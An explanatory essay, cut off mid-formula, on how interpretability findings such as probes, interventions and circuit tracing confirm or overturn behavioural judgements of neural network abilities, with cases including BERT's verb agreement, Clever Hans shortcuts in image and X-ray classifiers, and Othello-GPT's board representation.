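# When looking inside a neural network confirms or overturns a judgement of what it can do

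## What can an internal finding do to a judgement based on behaviour?

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, almost always make English verbs agree with their subjects. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a good model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the singular "cabinet" comes right before the verb. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) found a pattern of activity in BERT, an older Google language model, that encodes whether the subject is singular or plural. When they reversed the pattern, the share of correct verbs fell from 91.7% to 15.4%.

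People attribute competences and mental states to AI systems mostly because of how the systems behave. They say that a program can add if it returns correct sums, or that it knows the rules of a game if it makes only legal moves. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the causal workings inside neural networks, offers a second source of evidence for or against these attributions. The usual reason for wanting one, given in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025), is that many different algorithms can solve the same task, so a model's success does not show how the model achieves it. Hao and Linzen's experiment supported what the behaviour had already suggested. Other experiments have counted against judgements based on behaviour, and people disagree about how much weight to give them, because it is not obvious that facts about how a system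 produces its answers can overturn a judgement about what it can do.

### Performance and competence

The linguist Noam Chomsky drew the distinction behind this question in 1965. Performance is how a system does on a task, and competence is the underlying capacity that people take the performance to show. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence without referring to knowledge, as a system's computational capacity to meet a task's standard of success under ideal conditions. A system can perform well without competence, like a student who cheats on a test, or perform badly despite having it, like a student who panics.

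Success is therefore only defeasible evidence of competence. It gives a reason to accept the attribution, but further information can take that reason away. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, name two common ways in which a language model can be right for the wrong reasons. Its training text may have contained the test items or very similar ones, or it may exploit a surface pattern that happens to go with the right answer. A model that matched every verb to the nearest noun would do perfectly on sentences where the subject comes directly before the verb, which is why linguists put a noun such as "cabinet" between the two. *Representation in large language models* (2025) cites a documented case in which BERT, tested on whether one sentence follows from another, relied on the rule that a sentence implies any other sentence built from its words. By that rule,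 "the judge saw the doctor" implies "the doctor saw the judge".

Careful behavioural tests can rule out many simple explanations of a model's success, such as a rule that matches the verb to the nearest noun. Millière and Buckner mention models that learned only from text in which subject and verb were adjacent, but still chose correct verbs when many words separated them.

A model can fail a test of a competence it has, so failure is equally defeasible evidence that the competence is missing. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, whose work Millière and Rathkopf discuss, tested agreement in two ways. They asked models which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and they separately compared the probabilities that the models gave to each sentence. Comparing probabilities often produced better results, because answering the question also requires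 a model to judge grammar explicitly. A failure can also mislead when models and people are tested under different conditions. In one comparison, people beat language models on agreement in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. A failure can also come from the form of the input. Language models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", and Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, compare this to a limit of perception, since the word reaches the model in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", not as separate letters.

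### Defeaters

The philosopher John Pollock described how further information can take away a reason for a belief, and his terms fit the present question well. In his example, someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then reports that some are not. His report is a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that the conclusion is false. Next Simon, whom everyone trusts, warns that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's warning is what Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, calls an undercutting defeater, because it removes the support that Herbert's report gave to his claim. It is not evidence about the colour of swans, since an incompetent ornithologist may still be right by accident. Once Herbert's report is discounted, the original belief about swans is justified again. A defeater can therefore be defeated itself, which matters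 for internal evidence.

Grzankowski and colleagues apply this way of thinking to language models. They hold that it is reasonable to credit a fluent, coherent system with some mental states until a defeater is found, and they examine two strategies for finding one. In the robustness strategy, a critic points to failures on new or slightly altered tasks and argues that the supposed capacity no longer best explains the successes. In the etiological strategy, the critic offers a different causal account of the behaviour. Both strategies are meant to undercut the behavioural evidence for mental states, but Grzankowski and colleagues think neither gives a conclusive case against attributing them to language models. Internal evidence bears most directly on the etiological strategy, because it can help decide which causal account is correct.

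An internal finding can affect an attribution in four ways. The table gives an imagined finding for each, using the claim that a language model keeps track of whether the subject is singular or plural.

| Effect | A finding that would have this effect | Result for the attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | An internal state carries the subject's number, and the choice of verb depends on it | It gains support |
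| Rebut | The choice of verb depends only on the nearest noun | It is false |
| Undercut | The network memorised the test sentences and retrieves their verbs | It loses the support of the test but may still be true |
| Replace | The network carries the number across short gaps and loses it across long ones | A narrower attribution takes its place |

Whether a finding rebuts a claim or narrows it depends partly on how the claim is worded. The finding about long gaps rebuts the claim that a model tracks grammatical number in every English sentence, but it narrows the weaker claim that the model "has learned agreement".

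Finding that a network's mechanism differs from the human one is not enough to overturn a judgement that the network has an ability. Millière and Rathkopf call the assumption that it is enough "mechanistic chauvinism". They look instead at whether the mechanism is general. On their account, a network can add if it uses a general method, even one unlike anything taught in schools, but not if it retrieves memorised sums, because that method does not extend to new ones.

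How much weight mechanism deserves also depends on what we mean when we attribute a mental state to a system. Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them makes the best sense of its behaviour and dispositions. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett are its best-known defenders. Representational realism is the view that having a mental state requires internal states with the right content and causal role. On this view, two systems could behave alike while only one had a given belief.

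### What is inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers (768 of them in the standard version of BERT). These lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. The model then uses the final list to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. GPT-type models use these probabilities to predict the next token, whereas BERT uses them to fill in a blank anywhere in a sentence.

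Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. For a given token, a head computes how relevant the other available tokens are and brings over a weighted mixture of information from them. For example, a head can carry the plural number of "keys" to the position after "cabinet", where the model has to produce a verb. The second part is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then applies a simple function that lets strong signals through and damps weak ones. Pythia-1b, a small model released for research, has 16 layers, each with 8 attention heads and 8,192 MLP neurons.

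Training sets the weights in these sums. The activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input. Interpretability researchers work mostly with activations, which they record and alter.

Single neurons are often hard to interpret. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) cites a neuron in an image classifier that responded both to lipstick and to wild boars. The leading explanation, set out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), is that networks encode properties as directions in the space of activations, so each property is spread over many neurons and each neuron helps encode many properties. A network can then encode far more properties than it has neurons, though the properties interfere with one another to some extent. To separate them, researchers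 train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a list of activations as a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero. They hope that each nonzero entry, called a feature, stands for one recognisable thing, such as "plural noun".

### From probe to intervention

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property from a network's activations. To build one for grammatical number, they run many sentences through the model, record the list of activations *r* at the subject, and fit weights *θ* and a constant *b* so that σ(*θ*·*r* + *b*) gives the probability that the subject is singular, where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe is also accurate on new sentences, the activations carry information about number. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, found that probes on BERT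 removed nearly all uncertainty about the grammatical number of visible nouns and verbs at every layer. At a blanked-out verb, the probes detected no information about number at the start, but it built up over the first seven layers.

A successful probe shows that information can be extracted from a network. Lasri and colleagues point out that this is necessary for the network to use the information, but not sufficient. Solinsky and Pakhomov found instances in Pythia-70m, a very small model, where several features mark plural nouns but altering them has no effect on the verb.

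To show that a network uses information found in its activations, researchers have to change those activations and see what happens to the output. Such a change is called an intervention. The simplest kind is an ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average value. Other interventions replace the activations with those from a different sentence, or shift them along a chosen direction.

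Hao and Linzen's experiment shows the whole procedure. They trained a linear probe for number on 4,000 activation lists from BERT and took the probe's weights as a direction, *b*₁. They then erased that direction from the data, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process until they had eight directions. Any activation list *h* has a coordinate λ along each of them, and the intervention replaces *h* with

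*h* − α(λ₁*b*₁ + … + λ₈*b*₈).

With α = 1, the coordinates along these directions become zero, which should erase grammatical number and reduce accuracy to about 50%, the level expected from guessing. With α = 2 or more, the coordinates change sign. If these directions encode number for BERT, the model should then treat singular subjects as plural and plural subjects as singular, and accuracy should fall towards zero. Accuracy was 15.4%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the intervention did more than damage the model.

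That figure comes from changing all positions in the eighth layer. When Hao and Linzen changed only the subject's position there, accuracy fell no further than 57.5%. It fell less because of sentences such as "The author that admires the teachers is happy", where the verb "admires" also shows that the author is singular and BERT had spread this information over several positions. In sentences without a second clue, changing only the subject's position in the earlier layers brought accuracy close to zero.

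Two checks strengthen the finding. The intervention did not harm BERT's predictions of words other than nouns and verbs, while a similar change along eight random directions multiplied its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 52.8 on average. The effect also appeared in 25 versions of BERT trained from different random starting values. However, the headline figure uses α = 5, which moves each coordinate to the opposite side, four times as far out as it started, although smaller values of α gave the same pattern. All the test sentences also followed one template, and verbs in ordinary text may also depend on other things.

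Lasri and colleagues also made agreement worse, by erasing the information about number that Hao and Linzen had reversed. Erasing it at the noun harmed agreement only up to the eighth layer, and erasing it at the verb harmed agreement only after the ninth, so the information moves from noun to verb between those layers or earlier. Cutting the direct attention from verb to noun lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points, while cutting all attention to the noun lowered it by up to 40, so most of the information passes through other words.

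An intervention that works is much better evidence than one that does nothing. Hao and Linzen first found no effect in BERT's last three layers. They had trained their probes at the subject's position, but by that depth the information had moved to the verb. When they trained new probes there, intervening in the last layer reduced accuracy to 7.6%. Someone who had stopped at the first result might have concluded that the last layers hold no usable encoding of grammatical number. Hao and Linzen note that their method can never prove that BERT does not use such an encoding. Internal evidence can thus confirm an attribution more easily than a failure to find something can rebut one. A convincing rebuttal has to show what the network does instead.

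According to Millière and Buckner, most naturalistic theories of representation require that an internal state carry information about a thing and that the system use that information. Probes test the first condition, and interventions test the second. Millière and Buckner also give a test for error. Suppose a model gives a singular subject a plural verb. If the probe reads "plural" at that moment, and correcting the activations also corrects the verb, there is good reason to say that the model misrepresented the subject. Both methods were also used in the best-known case in this literature, Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello.

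### Circuits and circuit tracing

A direction in one layer is only a piece of a mechanism. A circuit is the part of a network that causes its behaviour on a given task. For agreement, it must at least register the subject's number, carry it to the place where the verb comes, and favour the matching form. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, looked for this circuit in Pythia-1b. They measured the gap between the log probabilities of the right verb and the wrong one, and tested each candidate set of components for necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when they replace the components' activations with average values. Sufficiency is how far the gap moves when they swap in activations from the sentence with the opposite number, relative to how far it moves when the subject itself changes. By these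 measures, 18 of more than 130,000 neurons and one of 128 attention heads carry the main channel for agreement.

Yao and colleagues also followed the circuit through training. The model was 99.0% accurate after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps and 94.8% accurate at the end, so its behaviour hardly changed. But the circuit shrank, and a third attention head replaced the two that had carried the subject's number. This change was not visible in the model's behaviour, but it does not undermine the attribution, because the new parts do the same job as the old ones. The errors at the end of training came in sentences with a distracting noun of the opposite number. Since the model has a circuit for the subject's number, these errors look more like lapses of performance than a missing competence.

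Finding a circuit in this way requires a task chosen in advance and many matched sentences. In 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, introduced circuit tracing, which starts from a single prompt. Researchers first train a substitute for the model's MLP layers, built from sparse features of the kind described above, to reproduce the layers' output as closely as possible. They then run the prompt, keep the attention patterns from the original model, and add a correction for whatever the substitute gets wrong. This lets them calculate the direct influence of one feature on another as a simple product. From these influences they build a graph that leads from the words of the prompt through intermediate features to the predicted token. They prune the graph to its strongest links and label the features by the texts that activate them. Because the graph describes the substitute, it is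 a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen the features in the original and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

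## When have classifiers scored well by using the wrong features?

In the early 1900s a German horse called Clever Hans became famous for seeming to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers to sums with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was watching the people around him, who knew the answer and unknowingly gave it away through small changes in posture and expression. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans could no longer answer when he could not see the questioner's face.

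Pfungst did this without knowing anything about the horse's brain. He varied whether Hans could see the questioner, which should make no difference to an animal that can add. Discovering the cue undercut the evidence from the public shows, because Hans would have tapped the right answers there whether or not he could add. Hans's failures without the cue also rebutted the claim that he could add.

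Machine learning researchers call it a Clever Hans effect when a system gets the right answers from a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the test data but is not what the task was meant to measure. Bob Sturm, whom *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research* cites, calls such a system a "horse". Ordinary testing rarely exposes the shortcut, because the test examples usually come from the same collection as the training examples and the shortcut works on both.

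### Shortcuts in images

The best-known case in machine learning also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of system that summarises an image by statistics of its small patches. Both had excellent test scores on categories such as "horse", "car" and "train".

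To find out which parts of a photograph produced a decision, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the classifier's score for a category, *f*(*x*), and passes this score backwards through the system, dividing it at each step among the inputs that contributed to it. Each of the *d* pixels ends up with a relevance *R*, and the relevances add up to the original score:

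*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*_d = *f*(*x*).

These values form a heatmap when plotted over the photograph. The neural network's heatmap was brightest on the horse and its rider. For some photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, over a small tag naming the picture's source. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse photographs carried such a tag.

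The heatmap suggested an explanation, and Lapuschkin and colleagues tested it by editing the photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score but barely changed the neural network's. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's output from "car" to "horse". These behavioural tests confirmed the explanation. They could have exposed the shortcut without any internal analysis, but only if someone had already thought of the tag.

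This weakens the high test score as evidence that the classifier recognises horses, but it does not show that the classifier never recognises one. When Lapuschkin and colleagues automatically grouped the heatmaps for all the horse photographs, they found four strategies. One relied on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other parts of the riding setting, and two on the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones.

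The same grouping showed that the neural network relied on a shortcut for some photographs of aeroplanes. It used the padding added at the edges to make each picture square, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. The researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand and missed this. Inspecting some examples and finding no shortcuts is therefore weak evidence that a system uses none.

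In another of their cases, it is less clear that the judgement of the network's ability was overturned. A network that outscored people at a pinball video game never used the flippers. It nudged the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch. The network was good at the video game, but a physical machine would have registered a tilt and ended its turn. The heatmaps showed no relevance on the flippers, which supports replacing "plays pinball well" with a narrower description of what the network can do.

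In medicine, shortcuts can lead to wrong diagnoses. For *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

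A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals together, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. It also did worse on each of its own hospitals separately, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The combined score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of those from the NIH, so a network could rank many pairs of X-rays correctly just by recognising the hospital. A rule that used only each hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the combined test.

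The X-rays do give the hospital away. A separate network that Zech and colleagues trained for the purpose identified it for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. Metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right were a strong clue, but most regions of an NIH X-ray were enough by themselves. Like a successful probe, this result shows that information is available, not that the pneumonia network uses it. (Probes can also take shortcuts, and some that researchers trained to detect truth had learned a surface correlate.)

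Changing the training data gave better evidence that the network used the hospital an X-ray came from to predict pneumonia. Zech and colleagues put together groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on new X-rays from these hospitals and 0.732 on those from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score on new X-rays from the two hospitals rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The Indiana scores are imprecise because that collection had only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the difference is large.

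The evidence against the network is almost entirely behavioural. It undermines the score of 0.931 but not the network's lesser ability to detect pneumonia within one hospital, where recognising the hospital cannot help. Even the scores within one hospital may be too high. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell ward X-rays from emergency department X-rays without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

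Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks on the same kind of data. The positive images came from an online collection, much of it cropped from scientific articles, and the negative images came from the NIH, so every systematic difference between the two sources was correlated with the diagnosis. The networks did well on new images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

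DeGrave and colleagues then computed saliency maps, which estimate from a network's gradients how much each pixel affects the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, the edges of the image and the patient's shoulders. To test whether the markers affected the output, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Almost none of 1,000 swaps of random patches had as large an effect. These numbers come from one pair of images, so we can't tell from them how often the effect is that strong.

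Behavioural tests alone can miss shortcuts, because some shortcuts also work at new hospitals. If men are more likely than women to have COVID-19 at both the original and the new hospitals, a network that can tell a patient's sex from an X-ray will score better at both. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise sex, and the direction of the X-ray beam, in images from new hospitals, so a network could pass an external test without detecting the disease. Together, the external test and the analysis of the network gave reason to discount most of the score, though DeGrave and colleagues attribute a minority of the network's performance to genuine signs of COVID-19.

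Better data can remove at least some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a follow-up from 2023, found that sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early open collection from computer scientists, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

### Shortcuts in language

Language models have used single words as shortcuts. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, tested BERT on a task in which each item contains a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, the unstated assumptions that link a reason to a claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best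 run got 77% of the items right, three points below people without training in the task.

BERT's high score surprised Niven and Kao because nobody had given it the background knowledge that the items seemed to require. The strongest word cue they found was "not". It appeared in only one of the two warrants in 64% of the items, and that warrant was correct 61% of the time. BERT still reached 71% accuracy when they trained it on the warrants alone, without the claims and reasons needed to make an argument.

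Niven and Kao then cancelled out the cues by adding a copy of each item with its claim negated. Negating the claim makes the other warrant correct, so each cue now appeared equally often in correct and incorrect warrants. BERT's best run fell to 53%, and its average was 50%, the same as guessing. They concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension".

All of this evidence is behavioural. The result from the warrants alone weakens the original score as evidence that BERT understood the arguments. It does not prove that BERT ignored the argument when it had one, because the BERT that saw only warrants was trained separately. The result on the balanced items is direct evidence that BERT did not understand the arguments, since a system that did should still have done well. But this result applies to BERT after training on 1,210 items in which the cues helped predict the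 answer. Different training might have taught it to understand the arguments.

A test is even more informative when a shortcut leads to wrong answers rather than guessing. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, designed such a test for inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that models relied on the word-overlap rule, by which a sentence implies any other sentence built from its words. They also tested two narrower rules. Under the first, a sentence implies any unbroken string of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced". Under the second, a sentence implies any complete phrase or clause inside it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept". The standard training set favours such rules, with 2,158 examples that fit the word-overlap rule and only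 261 that contradict it.

McCoy and colleagues' test set, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs, and the rules give the wrong answer for half of them. They tested four models, including BERT, that did well on the standard test. The models were almost always right when the rules were right, but when the rules were wrong, most scores were below 10%, although guessing would have given 50%. Such low scores suggest that the models were following a systematic rule, not merely lacking an ability. The test therefore gave strong evidence of how the models chose their answers, without any internal analysis.

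BERT did not apply the rules everywhere, since it was right about 49% of the time when the clause came after a word such as "if". It was never right when the second sentence swapped the subject and the object, even though it handles subject-verb agreement well, which requires telling the two apart. McCoy and colleagues therefore put much of the blame on the training data, and adding examples like those in HANS reduced the errors. Their result rebuts the claim that these models, as trained, could judge inference in general, but it does not show that BERT had no information about who did what to whom.

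### Shortcuts in foundation models

All of these systems are now obsolete. Developers today mostly start from a foundation model, a network trained on a very large general collection of data, and adapt it to many tasks. These models can still learn shortcuts despite their varied training data. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues found shortcuts in several image models that had learned without labels for any particular task (*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the work, points out that such a flaw can spread to every system built on the same foundation model.

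One of the models was PubMedCLIP, which was trained on medical images. Kauffmann and colleagues built a COVID-19 classifier on it, using X-rays from the same two sources as DeGrave and colleagues. The classifier was 88.6% accurate overall. It was right about every X-ray from the NIH but wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the negative images from the online collection.

To find the cause, the researchers used an existing extension of relevance propagation that works on pairs of images. It takes a model's similarity score for two images and divides it among pairs of features, one from each image. The analysis showed that PubMedCLIP treated two COVID-positive X-rays as similar because both had written annotations. The researchers did not need to know where the images came from or what task the model would later be used for. This is an advantage over a behavioural test, which requires a task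 and a suspicion about what might go wrong.

General-purpose models had similar problems. CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, matched two pictures of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. When the researchers put the logo on every picture in a test with eight kinds of truck, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, responded to people in pictures of fish. On only the pictures with people, where a person's presence no longer helped to tell one fish from another, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. These drops are modest, and CLIP was still right about four times out of five, so it did not depend on the logo alone. The findings therefore qualify the judgement that these models can recognise trucks and fish more than they overturn it.

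A shortcut can do more damage when conditions change after testing. Kauffmann and colleagues also examined a simple factory inspection system, which flags a product if its picture differs too much from pictures of sound products. Using relevance propagation, they found that the system relied partly on very fine detail in the background. They then switched to a higher-quality method of resizing the pictures, which smooths such detail away, and the share of defects the system missed rose from 4% to 26%.

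For current language models, much of the evidence is behavioural and less specific. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) tested whether these models can tell which expressions refer to the same thing, such as "Robert" and "he". The models did well on standard tests but often failed after slight changes to the context that would not trouble a person. Millière and Buckner describe sceptics who take this kind of brittleness as a sign that the models succeed only on cases close to their training examples. Such failures weaken the case for a general competence, but unless a shortcut is identified, they don't show what the models are doing.

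### Predictive features that people do not use

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier fail. In a famous case, a change too small for people to see led a network to label a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that such errors occur because networks respond to patterns that people cannot see but that do predict the category. Many researchers had instead taken the errors as a sign that networks had fitted noise in their training data. The paper's argument is a reason to be careful about calling a feature wrong, which assumes that some other feature is the right one.

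They define a feature as any function *f* that assigns a number to an image *x*. Suppose that the correct label *y* is either +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, that is, if

E[*y*·*f*(*x*)] ≥ *ρ* for some *ρ* > 0.

It is robust if it remains useful after an adversary has made the most harmful small change *δ* to each image:

E[min over *δ* of *y*·*f*(*x* + *δ*)] ≥ *γ* for some *γ* > 0.

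Ordinary training favors features that help predict the label, whether or not they are robust, so a classifier will use a faint texture that predicts "cat" just as it uses ears or a tail.

To show that useful but non-robust features exist, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that looks mislabelled. They might alter a picture of a dog imperceptibly, so that a standard network classified it as a cat, and label it "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal ones with correct labels. The images came from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, so guessing would get 10% right. The network got 63.3% right when they had chosen the false labels at random. It got 43.7% right when they had given all images in a category the same false label, even though the visible features then consistently indicated the wrong answer. A network trained on the original images and labels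 gets 95.3% right.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that exploit predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in the weights of one particular network. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such bugs. Their experiment still shows that using features people can't see does not by itself discredit a classifier, and assuming that it does would be a form of mechanistic chauvinism.

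A feature can be predictive without being a good one. The test images in the experiment came from the same collection as the training images, so the photographers' tags would pass a test like that too. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, accepts that the features are not mere noise but suggests that they may be artifacts rather than real features. Artifacts are predictive patterns that arise from the way a system processes its input. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, carries information about where the light is but is not part of the scene. Buckner also describes a forest in Germany where flickering sunlight reliably brought on a migraine aura during bicycle rides. The aura was a perfect sign of being in that forest on a sunny day, but it was not a feature of the forest.

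But some features that people cannot perceive are real. Many birds have an additional type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. Buckner connects the problem of distinguishing such features from artifacts with Nelson Goodman's riddle of induction. Goodman defined "grue" as green before some future time and blue after it. Every emerald found so far has been both green and grue, but only "green" seems a sound basis for predicting what later emeralds will look like. We cannot use past success to distinguish the two, or to distinguish a real but unfamiliar feature from an artifact.

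Buckner proposes other ways to tell whether a feature is real or an artifact. Researchers could find out which choices in a network's design produce which features, and check whether very different learning methods arrive at the same ones. They could also test whether acting on a feature gives them control over what they are studying. If scientists could control how a protein folds by acting on a pattern that a network had found, this would be strong evidence that the pattern was not an artifact. Buckner grants that some sciences may have to settle for weaker evidence. Even if a feature is real, people might never be able to understand it. They might then predict and control more of nature without being able to explain it.

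Adding a photographer's tag to a picture of a car does not put a horse in it, so the tag is clearly the wrong feature by the test of intervention. The hospital markers are harder to judge because, as Buckner says, whether something counts as an artifact depends on the purpose of the investigation. A third of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, so someone estimating a patient's risk could reasonably use the fact that an X-ray came from there. That information is the wrong feature only if people credit the network with detecting signs of pneumonia in the lungs. Zech and colleagues' findings weaken that claim, but not the claim that the network can predict which X-rays from these two hospitals have the label.

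## Does a network trained on Othello moves keep track of the board?

A network could also use shortcuts to predict legal moves in a board game. In Othello, the corner squares are never playable in the first few moves, so a network could avoid some illegal moves just by counting the moves so far. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked whether a transformer trained only on lists of Othello moves kept track of the discs on the board.

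*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) had already used a board game to study whether language models track the state of a world they know only through text. Games suit this because researchers can work out the exact position after every move. The chess study relied on the models' predicted moves, whereas Li and colleagues looked for the position in the activations.

### The game and the network

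Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares, named A1 to H8. It begins with two black and two white discs on the four central squares. Players take turns placing a disc of their own colour on an empty square. The new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight or diagonal line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. All the trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move passes, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

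A record of an Othello game lists only the squares on which the players put their discs. Discs never leave the board, so the record shows which squares are occupied, but the discs' colours are harder to work out. If Black opens at C5, the white disc on D5 turns black. If White replies at C6, D5 turns white again, but if White replies at C4, it stays black. The record lists White's reply but not its effect on D5. Each change of colour depends on the colours of other discs at that moment, which depend on earlier changes, so the obvious way to find the position is to replay the whole game.

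Li and colleagues gave each of the 60 playable squares its own token and trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next token. The input did not describe the board or indicate that C4 is next to C5. The 20 million training games consisted of random legal moves, so the network could not learn any strategy from them. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

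Memorised games cannot explain this result. Li and colleagues trained another copy of the network on 20 million games, none of which began with C5. Othello has four possible opening moves, so this left out a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still only 0.02%. Some test positions may have occurred in the training games, because different orders of moves can lead to the same position, but the network received only moves.

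### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues tested whether the activations contain the position by training a probe for each square to tell whether it was empty, black or white. Linear probes did badly, getting at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer, compared with 26.7% for the best linear probe on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which have an extra layer of their own, got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer.

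A more powerful probe gives weaker evidence that the network keeps track of the board, because the probe might compute the position from information about the moves. Li and colleagues checked this by training the same nonlinear probes on an untrained network, whose activations also contain some information about the moves. Those probes were wrong about at least 25.4% of squares, so the trained network, rather than the probe, probably did most of the computation needed to recover the board.

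In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes could read the board after all. They had a clue from individual neurons, one of which seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when Black was about to move, and to the opposite colours when White was. This makes sense if the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. When they labelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty" from that player's point of view, linear probes classified up to 99.6% of them correctly.

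Some simple algebra shows why the earlier linear probes failed. Let *m* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *p* be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. If +1 stands for black and −1 for white, the disc's colour is

*c* = *m* × *p*.

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, and no weighted sum of *m* and *p* always equals their product. A nonlinear probe can compute that product. The linear probes therefore failed because of the labels the researchers chose, which is another reason not to treat a failed search as proof that a network lacks a representation.

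A successful probe also needs a suitable comparison. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured how much of the board can be predicted without working out any changes of colour. A classifier given only whether each square had been played on, by whom, and how long ago was right about roughly 80% of squares. A linear probe for black and white scored lower, at 74%, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network works out the colour changes.

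The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. Garg calls the summary's accuracy the floor and calculates how much of the remaining gap a probe closes:

(probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor).

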